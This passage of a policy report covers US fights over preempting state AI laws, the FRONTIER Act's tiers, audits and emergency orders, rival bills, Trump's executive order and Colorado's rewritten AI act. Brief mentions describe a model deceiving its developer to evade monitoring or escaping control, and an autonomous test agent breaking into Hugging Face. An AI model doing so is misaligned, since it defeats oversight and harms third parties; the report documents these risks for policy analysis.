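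Because the defense act is not a reconciliation bill, sponsors could have written a direct ban into it without inventing a grant to attach it to, which had been the main problem in the summer. But the defense act needs 60 votes in the Senate, so some Democrats had to agree to the package. Democrats opposed the ban, and so did several Republican lawmakers and governors, as Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported. Parents, unions and faith leaders campaigned against it again.

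On December 2 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the ban, though Republicans were still looking at other places for it. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) presented his remarks as a sign that the campaign for the ban had failed. Neither chamber voted on it, so no member had to go on record as senators had in July. Both chambers passed the defense act by wide margins, and Trump signed it on December 18. He had issued his executive order against state AI laws earlier that month.

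Congress was willing to legislate on AI in the same act, a 1,259-page bill with a title devoted to AI and other emerging technologies (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). Kraus notes that most successful federal AI lawmaking since late 2022 has come through the annual defense bill. Because leaders need to pass that bill every year, it suits provisions that few members oppose strongly, but not a measure that gives opponents in both parties a reason to hold up military policy.

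### A ban without a federal standard

Neither attempt would have replaced the state laws it stopped with federal rules. A company subject to a suspended deepfake or hiring law would have had no equivalent federal duty. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the House text "barren of substitute oversight" and argues that it strained the constitutional limits on preemption because it barred state laws whether or not they conflicted with any federal rule.

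The constitutional argument is uncertain. Congress has barred state rules before while loosening its own, most clearly in the 1978 airline deregulation law, and the Supreme Court has enforced that ban. But federal agencies still regulated airline safety. The general laws that would still have applied to AI, such as those on fraud and discrimination, do not require a developer to test a model before release or report an incident.

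Some supporters wanted a federal law to follow. Cruz had said he would introduce one, and Patrick Hedger of NetChoice called on Congress to pass AI legislation based on the work of a House task force. They could argue that a pause would give Congress time to write the law before state rules became too entrenched to replace. The privacy bills suggest that a pause could instead make a federal law less likely, because preemption was what Democrats had to trade for consumer rights. Companies given ten years without state AI laws would have much less reason to accept federal duties, and members who wanted those duties would have little left to offer them.

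Blackburn's condition that federal law come first therefore mattered beyond her own vote. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft partly met it by pairing a three-year freeze with a federal role for CAISI.

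## The FRONTIER Act: what it would require and why it has not reached a vote

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks rewriting the frontier safety part of their June draft and introduced it on July 23, 2026, as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and receive the companies' reports, and the commerce secretary could temporarily stop work on a dangerous model. In exchange, states could no longer regulate AI developers on three subjects that overlap with the federal duties. The House has not voted on the bill, and the bill's two lead sponsors no longer agree about the state-law provision.

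### Which companies the bill would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to every frontier developer. Later fine-tuning would count toward the 10^26 operations that make a model a frontier model, so a company could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a smaller model. Its revenue and spending would then determine what further requirements it must meet.

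| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; summarize the risks of internal use every three months; register and pay a fee |
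| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire an independent verification organization (IVO), which reports at least every six months |

A company must meet both financial thresholds to enter a tier. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion of its investors' money and earned $2 billion would stay in the large tier, and no IVO would assess it, however capable its models were. The June draft set a single threshold for its main duties, $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That threshold would have excluded a well-funded laboratory with few sales. The bill would cover such a laboratory once its revenue averaged about $17 million a year.

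The Under Secretary could raise all of these thresholds but not lower them. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithms and hardware when setting them. Better algorithms let a developer get the same abilities from less computing, which is a reason to lower the 10^26-operation threshold. If a company built a dangerous model with fewer operations, only Congress could bring it under the act.

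Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also happen in one of three ways. In the first, the model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, and that help is not publicly available. In the second, the model acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In the third, the model evades the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gave thousands of patients bad medical advice would fall outside the definition, even if more than 50 of them died.

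### What the companies would have to do

A safety framework explains how a company decides whether a model has a dangerous ability and how it responds if so. It would also have to cover how the company protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its decisions about using a model internally before release. California, New York and Illinois already require something similar, but under the FRONTIER Act the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for the contents within 180 days of enactment.

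In the annual audit, the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. An IVO, which needs a license from the Under Secretary, instead judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

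That standard will be hard to apply. An IVO might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance that the same model helps someone make a pathogen, and the bill includes no method for this. Applicants for a license would propose their own benchmarks and methods for the Under Secretary to approve, so two IVOs could reach different verdicts on the same model.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that opposed the 2025 pause on state laws, also objects that companies would make this judgment themselves before releasing a model. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that they have a strong incentive to release. The objection is right about timing, since a developer would not need an IVO's approval before a release. But an IVO would see the developer's unredacted records and send its reports to the Under Secretary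 and the developer at the same time.

The bill is weaker on what happens after a bad report. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is adequate. The bill penalizes developers for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or file the paperwork, but not for ignoring its advice. The Under Secretary's rules must address when corrective action is mandatory, which may close the gap, but a company could challenge such a rule in court as going beyond the statute. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, found the same weakness in the June draft and wanted a clear enforcement power in the text.

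IVOs would also be almost immune from lawsuits. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organizations would risk assessing a model that might cause billions of dollars in damage. But with this immunity, an IVO's main incentive to do careful work would be the threat of losing its license. It would be accountable to the Under Secretary and hardly at all to the people harmed. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, nevertheless praised the bill for creating a market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes", according to *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

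### One company's duties, with dates

Suppose the act became law on March 1, 2027, and an invented company, Tamarack Labs, had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Over the previous three years it had earned $400 million and spent $3 billion on AI, so it would count as a large frontier developer under the act.

From the outset, Tamarack would have to publish a report whenever it released a new or substantially changed model, covering the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessment results. The Under Secretary would have until August 28, 2027 to set minimum requirements for frameworks and open a confidential channel for reporting incidents. By March 1, 2028, Tamarack would have to publish its framework, hire an auditor and register, naming anyone who owned 5 percent or more of the company if it was privately held. If the requirements arrived on time, it would have about six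 months to fit its framework to them.

If thieves copied the model's weights, the bill would count the theft as a critical safety incident. It also counts loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Tamarack would have to report the theft within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Tamarack would also have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours.

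Each day of delay would be a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. A report 20 days late could cost Tamarack $20 million, while registering 20 days late would cost $200,000. IAPP noted that the state laws cap total liability for an incident at between $1 million and $3 million, and that the June draft already had the much higher daily penalty. The federal attorney general could sue Tamarack, as could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports. States would therefore have a part in enforcement, even though they would lose the power to write their own rules on the subject.

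### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger left too little time.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. A final order lasts 90 days, so the secretary could keep a model off the market for up to 135 days before having to make a fresh finding, and could then renew the final order for 90 days at a time.

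The orders would cover modified versions of the model and, unless the secretary decided otherwise, new models trained largely on its outputs. Each day of violation could cost $10 million, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, so a mistaken order could cost a company more than a month of sales before any judge looked at it. The sponsors chose speed, which makes much more sense when a model is already helping someone attack a power grid than when a test result is disputed.

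Section 8 would also bar federal officials, including the president, from limiting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. Bullock argues that Congress needs to create a proper procedure because the administration had none in June 2026, when it used export controls to keep foreign nationals away from an Anthropic model. However, the restriction would apply only to actions taken on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so an administration could avoid it by arguing that an export order rested on some other national security reason.

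### From a 269-page draft to a bill

The Great American AI Act, the June 4 discussion draft, covered more than frontier safety. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists titles on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. The draft would have renewed a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. It would also have moved CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a nonregulatory agency, and given it $100 million a year to license auditors and oversee developers.

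Four other House members, two from each party, backed the draft at its release. But the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Its co-chairs, who include Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of labor unions, and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge objected to the draft's treatment of state law. The trade associations Business Software Alliance and Information Technology Industry Council supported it. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that progressives in Trahan's state were also pressing her.

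Republican support was uncertain too. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on AI companies, although Trump had signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity a few days before the draft came out. Bullock noted that neither sponsor seemed to have the backing of party leaders.

The draft was also so broad that, as a single bill, it might have gone to as many as eight House committees, Saxena reported, so Obernolte and Trahan divided it into 11 bills by subject. Over the summer, the Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte and Trahan both sit. LegiScan lists six sponsors, the same three Republicans and three Democrats who had backed the draft.

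The rewrite won over some critics. Public Knowledge had opposed the draft but called the bill "the best proposal (so far)" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*). Bullock, who had judged the June draft harmful on balance, called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Both had objected to how much state law the draft would displace, which the new version narrowed. The sponsors also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and removed the three-year expiry date.

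### How much state law the draft and the bill would displace

The three-year freeze in the June draft would have applied to any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Bullock's analysis of that phrase explains much of the opposition. No existing federal law uses it, so no court has ruled on what it means. He therefore compared it with wording that courts have interpreted. It is narrower than "relating to", the kind of wording in the SECURE Data Act, but broader than "expressly regulates", the phrase in the federal law on spam email, which covers only state laws that openly name the subject.

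Between those two, Bullock expected judges to look more at what a state law does than at its label. He relied on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a Supreme Court case about a federal law that stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. The Court struck down the ban because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by writing it as a sales ban.

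The same reasoning would apply to AI. The draft defined development to include setting training goals, training, fine-tuning, and deciding whether a model was safe enough to release. If a state ordered chatbot operators to keep their products from encouraging self-harm, and a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court might treat the order as a rule about development. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly have displaced parts of a Texas law that bans developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as California's rule on training-data summaries and Colorado's rewritten AI act. He was less sure about state laws on chatbots and children, such as Idaho's.

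He worried more about laws that states had not yet written. The freeze would have covered 2027 to 2029, when he expected the risks to grow and states to become willing to pass stricter laws. He proposed that the federal law displace only state rules on subjects it also regulates, which he called one-to-one preemption.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still pass general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases of AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. The Texas ban would probably survive because it is not about disclosure, audits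 or incident reports. Most of California's rule on training data would probably survive too.

The clause is still unclear because the bill does not define "new". A California company could argue that the state's frontier law imposes new obligations because they go beyond the federal ones. The state could answer that the obligations are not new because its law is older than the federal act. The sponsors' summary supports the company, but a court might give more weight to the text.

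The clause also reaches further than the federal duties. It applies to every company that builds an AI model, including those far below 10^26 operations. A state could not require a smaller developer to disclose how it manages catastrophic risk, even though the federal act would require nothing of that developer. The passage on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without limiting them to catastrophic ones, so it might block a state law requiring hospitals' AI suppliers to report errors that injured patients. ARI raised a similar concern about laws that protect patients and consumers.

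Critics also object to the act's timing. Section 9 would take effect on enactment, so if the act became law on March 1, 2027, the states would lose their powers that day. Large developers would not have to publish a federal framework until March 2028. Even if the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO as soon as the rules were due, the largest developers would have until August 2028 to hire one, and its first report might not arrive until early 2029. During that period, no one outside the companies would be legally required to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. That change would add little to developers' burden, because they already comply with the state laws.

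Broadband Breakfast reported at the time that under the June draft, the federal duties would have lapsed along with the limits on states. The FRONTIER Act removes that expiry date. Its permanence makes it easier to plan around but leaves states dependent on Congress to update the rules.

### The case for a ceiling and the case for a floor

In June, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsors the bill, repeated the warning about China and a patchwork of state laws that supporters of the 2025 ban had made, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*. CCIA, the technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Around $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group attributes to faster AI adoption, Broadband Breakfast reported.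 The figure depends on the group's own assumptions and has little bearing on the FRONTIER Act, which would leave most state AI laws alone.

The patchwork argument is weak for frontier safety because only three states have such laws, and Bullock describes their disclosure rules as substantially identical. A developer that complies with one already meets most of the requirements of the others. The stronger arguments for a federal ceiling concern what states might do next and who has the staff to regulate well. Bullock notes that Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to set detailed rules for them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, who may then compete by being lenient. He also thinks California's law lets a company comply with a very thin document, and cites xAI's framework as an example. A federal department with rulemaking power could require more.

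That depends on whether the department wants to. The commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and Bullock notes that the secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. If the department wrote minimal rules, California could add stricter ones under a federal floor but not under a federal ceiling.

In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states made a different argument, warning in a letter that the technology industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" against state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They were writing about the draft's three-year freeze, and the narrower clause addresses part of their concern. But a company can use even a weak preemption claim to delay a state law during litigation. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project,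 a group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

A Utah bill shows the practical difference. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator who spoke on the December panel, proposed requiring frontier developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill would also have required them to write child protection plans for popular chatbots and allowed whistleblowers to sue. It died in the state senate after the White House told senate leaders that the bill was "unfixable".

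If Utah had passed its bill, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would have voided the bill's requirements for safety plans and incident reports. The child protection plans would have survived under the exception for minors, and so would the whistleblower provision, which is outside the three subjects the Act preempts. If the Act instead set a federal minimum, its 72-hour incident reporting deadline would replace Utah's weaker 15-day deadline, and Utah's safety plan requirements would stand if they were more protective than the federal frameworks.

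Two safety plans may be harder to compare than two deadlines, because a state could demand more detail on cyberattacks and less on biological weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raised the question of who would decide which law was more protective. Unless the final text gives that job to an agency, courts would decide, one state law at a time.

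### The hearing that Obernolte hoped for

On September 16, 2026, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, to cancel a planned recess and vote on AI safeguards. The next day, with no part of the package having reached the House floor, Obernolte called the bills' progress "frustratingly slow". Saxena reported that he hoped the Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and that he said the separate bills could then be combined for a floor vote in December. Late-November articles on the bill in Broadband Breakfast mention no hearing. A bill that has not had a committee vote by early December has very little time left.

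Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates already agreed on disclosure, transparency and outside audits. If he is right, the federal duties are not the main obstacle. The bill arrived in late July of an election year, so its sponsors had a late start. The November elections then changed what each party could expect from waiting.

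On November 9, after Democrats had won both chambers, Lieu said he would reject any bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18. The next day, Trahan released a new summary of the FRONTIER Act under which states could exceed federal standards, as Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reported. She has not published the bill text. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues.

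Both positions are understandable. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept federal limits on state law, and a floor would remove much of what he got in return for accepting audits and emergency orders. Trahan had accepted a ceiling while Republicans controlled the House. Starting in January, her party will decide which bills the House votes on, so she has less reason to defend a concession that Lieu has ruled out.

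The revision could, however, lose the three Republican sponsors who made the July bill notable. A version without them could pass the House in January and still fail in the Senate or be vetoed. Until Trahan publishes the text, developers cannot tell whether to plan for one set of rules on catastrophic risk or several.

### Rival designs

Lieu introduced his own bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security instead of the Commerce Department. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million the year before. Companies would have to keep the ability to turn their systems off, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's figure.

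The two bills differ most on unreleased models. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced theirs, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test, an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu's bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to this break-in. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, and its emergency powers do not depend on a model being on the market. Lieu wants his bill passed before January and is also drafting a broader one on testing, audits and disclosure that would set a federal floor.

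In the Senate, Josh Hawley, who opposed the 2025 pause on state laws, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing program before release. The FRONTIER Act would instead let companies release a model and give the government power to intervene. Bullock counts the Hawley–Blumenthal bill among the few federal proposals bold enough to matter. In November, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of another proposal, the SAFE AI Act.

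Anthropic has also circulated confidential draft legislation, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the draft would not require evaluators to be licensed, and the government would have to persuade a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent before it could block a model. The model would stay on the market until the court ruled, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the block would come before the court's decision. Safety advocates called Anthropic's version weaker, and the company promised to rewrite its wording on state laws.

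Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further the following month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed placing evaluators inside the laboratories, letting the government block risky training, and making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor. The FRONTIER Act imposes no waiting period. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape rules in its own favor. The charge has some merit, because a leading developer can afford resident evaluators more easily than a challenger can. But the waiting period would most constrain the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

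## Executive orders against state AI laws, and Colorado's rewritten act

While Congress debated bills to limit state AI laws, the Trump administration tried to limit those laws using its existing powers. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, five months after the Senate struck the moratorium from the budget bill. By late November 2026, the order had not led to a court ruling against any state law, but Colorado, the only state whose law the order named, had replaced that law with a narrower one.

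### What the order told agencies to do

In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump justified his executive order by arguing that fifty sets of state rules are hard on start-ups, that some states regulate beyond their borders, and that some laws make companies build "ideological bias" into their models. The only law he cited was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

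The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason.

The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The order does not define "onerous", but the list must at least include laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. State frontier safety laws are mostly disclosure requirements, so Commerce could try to put them in the second group.

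A state with a law on the list would lose its "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, the federal broadband program. The administration says it saved this money by changing how the program pays for new networks. Every agency also had to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. Under those conditions, a state with no conflicting AI law could not pass one, and a state that already had one would have to promise not to enforce it while the grant lasted.

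The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centers and the states' own purchases of AI only from the legislation that White House advisers were to propose to Congress. The exemption does not restrict the task force, the Commerce list or the grant conditions, so the Justice Department could sue over a state child safety law without departing from the order.

### What the agencies had done a year later

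| Instruction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9, merged into a larger task force in October |
| Commerce list of "onerous" laws | March 11, 2026 | Still unpublished in late April |
| Commerce notice on broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Cannot exclude any state without the list |
| FTC policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Draft released for comment on July 1 |
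| Federal Communications Commission proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | No deadline until Commerce publishes the list |
| Proposal for legislation | No date set | Framework released on March 20 |

Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted after April 24 that Commerce had not released the order's list of state laws. Until Commerce does, no state can lose broadband money for having a listed law, and the communications commission has no deadline to start work on a disclosure standard. States also cannot tell which of their laws put money at risk, so the threat may influence legislators even though no agency has carried it out.

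In its March 20 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", a phrase from the order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied the same day that the framework was "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", Broadband Breakfast reported. The framework is not binding. The FRONTIER Act, introduced four months later, goes further than "minimally burdensome" suggests.

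Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force in a one-page memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which repeated the order's legal grounds and drew members from the department's civil and appellate lawyers. Her successor, Todd Blanche, folded it into a Super Intelligence Task Force in an October 13 memo, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The new task force mostly coordinates cases against criminals, fraudsters and foreign governments that misuse AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reported that it inherits the old group's staff and open matters, so the department has not given up its challenges to state laws, though they no longer have a dedicated unit.

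### Can existing federal law override the states?

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said the order would provide "the tools necessary" to push back against excessive state regulation, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Senator Ed Markey, who introduced a bill to block the order, called it an "illegal power grab". Because a president cannot repeal a state law, much of the dispute is about whether the Constitution or an existing federal statute already overrides the state laws the administration dislikes.

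The administration's most ambitious response to state AI laws is the FTC's proposed policy statement, which the commission voted 2 to 0 to release for comment. The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. According to the draft, a company deceives its customers if it changes a model's truthful output to obey a state law, so it cannot comply with both laws and the federal one prevails. The draft concluded that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

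EPIC replied in its July 31 comments that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law." The commission could answer that the FTC Act, which Congress passed, preempts state law and that the statement only explains how. That fairly describes implied preemption, but it gives the statement little force, because judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024. The FTC Act also has no clause displacing state law, and states have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside it for decades. Mondaq contrasts the task force's position with airline and clean air law, where Congress itself wrote the limits on the states.

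The FTC's theory also fits poorly when a state rule corrects a model's errors. If a lender's scoring model rates women below men with the same repayment record, a state rule that led the lender to fix the model would make its scores more accurate. The theory fits better if the scores were already accurate and the state forced the lender to change them, but even then the lender would deceive its customers only if it misdescribed what the new scores measured. A company that can obey the state law and describe its product honestly faces no conflict between the two.

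The claim about interstate commerce has become harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California rule on pork sales that mostly affected farmers in other states. The grant conditions are also doubtful, because the Court expects Congress to state clearly what a state must do in return for federal money, and Congress did not make BEAD grants depend on AI laws. The order allows for this by making states ineligible only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

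The lawsuits have the soundest legal basis of anything in the order, because courts ordinarily decide whether a state law is constitutional. But states keep enforcing their laws while a case is pending, unless a judge or an agreement stops them. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War*, written for companies, called federal preemption "a legal argument, not an operating environment". Even some supporters of the order want Congress to settle the matter. The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, wants Congress to set federal standards that distinguish child safety and transparency rules from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

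### Colorado's 2024 act and the suits against it

Colorado's act covered "high-risk" AI systems of any size, rather than frontier models in particular. High-risk systems were those that are a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, schooling or health care. The act required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that the state House passed the bill 41 to 22 and the Senate approved the final version 28 to 7. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024.

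A business could earn a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care if it ran a risk management program, completed an impact assessment, reviewed each system every year and published a statement about the systems it used. To do so, it also had to notify people affected by a decision, let them correct their data and appeal, and tell the attorney general within 90 days if it discovered that a system had discriminated.

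The act was due to apply from February 1, 2026. In a special session in August 2025, before Trump's order, legislators moved the date to June 30, 2026 after businesses complained about the act's complexity, according to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024, later updated). On March 17, 2026, before anyone had sued, a state working group proposed a much narrower law.

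xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on April 9. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) explains the main claims. xAI argued that the act would compel it to change what its Grok model says, in violation of the First Amendment. It also objected that the act reached any AI system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the company had built it.

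The United States joined the suit on April 24, on grounds the executive order had not listed. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection guarantee because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department could have joined without the order, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *xAI v. Weiser*).

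A court that accepted the department's first objection would also cast doubt on federal employment law, because Congress added a rule against some unintended disparities to that law in 1991. The department's objection to the diversity exemption was stronger, because courts rarely allow racial preferences. But a judge could have struck out the exemption and left the rest of the act alone.

No judge has decided either point. Colorado agreed to pause enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved the arrangement on April 27 (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, *Minute Order*, 2026). The order bars the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 act, or any replacement passed in the same session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state finishes writing its rules to make that request.

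### The replacement

Legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the rewrite to wider worries about overregulation, reflected in the administration's campaign and the European Union's decision to delay parts of its AI Act. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* adds that lawmakers had been trying to revise the act since 2024. Federal pressure probably helped the bill pass in two weeks, but Colorado would likely have weakened the act without it.

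Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the 2024 act's duty of reasonable care, along with its requirements for risk management programs, impact assessments, yearly reviews and reports of discrimination to the attorney general. It also removes the legal defense that act would have given businesses that adopted a recognized risk framework. EPIC accurately said the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

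The act's remaining duties mostly require businesses to tell people when software has affected a decision about them. The new act applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a decision about a person's education, job, home, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits, though it exempts many health care providers and insurers from most duties. The business must give notice beforehand and, if the decision goes against the person, explain within 30 days what part the tool played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties and, until 2030, must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the state's law department to carry out the act in its first year, enough for two-fifths of one position.

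The table shows how the expected start changed.

| Date | Event | Start date for companies to plan around |
|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | Polis signs the original act | February 1, 2026 |
| August 28, 2025 | Polis signs the postponement | June 30, 2026 |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump's order criticizes the act | June 30, 2026 |
| March 17, 2026 | Working group proposes a narrower law | June 30, 2026 |
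| April 9 and 24, 2026 | xAI sues, then the United States joins | June 30, 2026, if no court intervenes |
| April 27, 2026 | Court approves the pause | June 30, 2026, with enforcement at an unknown later date |
| May 14, 2026 | Polis signs the replacement | January 1, 2027, with enforcement at an unknown later date |
| August 11, 2026 | Attorney general files draft rules | Same |
| October 26, 2026 | Scheduled hearing on the draft rules | Same |

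*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) pointed out that the FTC's July 1 draft used Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as its example, although Polis had signed the repeal seven weeks earlier. The Justice Department's equal protection claim may have nothing left to apply to, because the new act contains neither the duty nor the diversity exemption that the department attacked. xAI could still amend its complaint to argue that the new notices are compelled speech. As of mid-November, the docket showed no ruling and no injunction request.

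### What a company that started in 2024 would have had to redo

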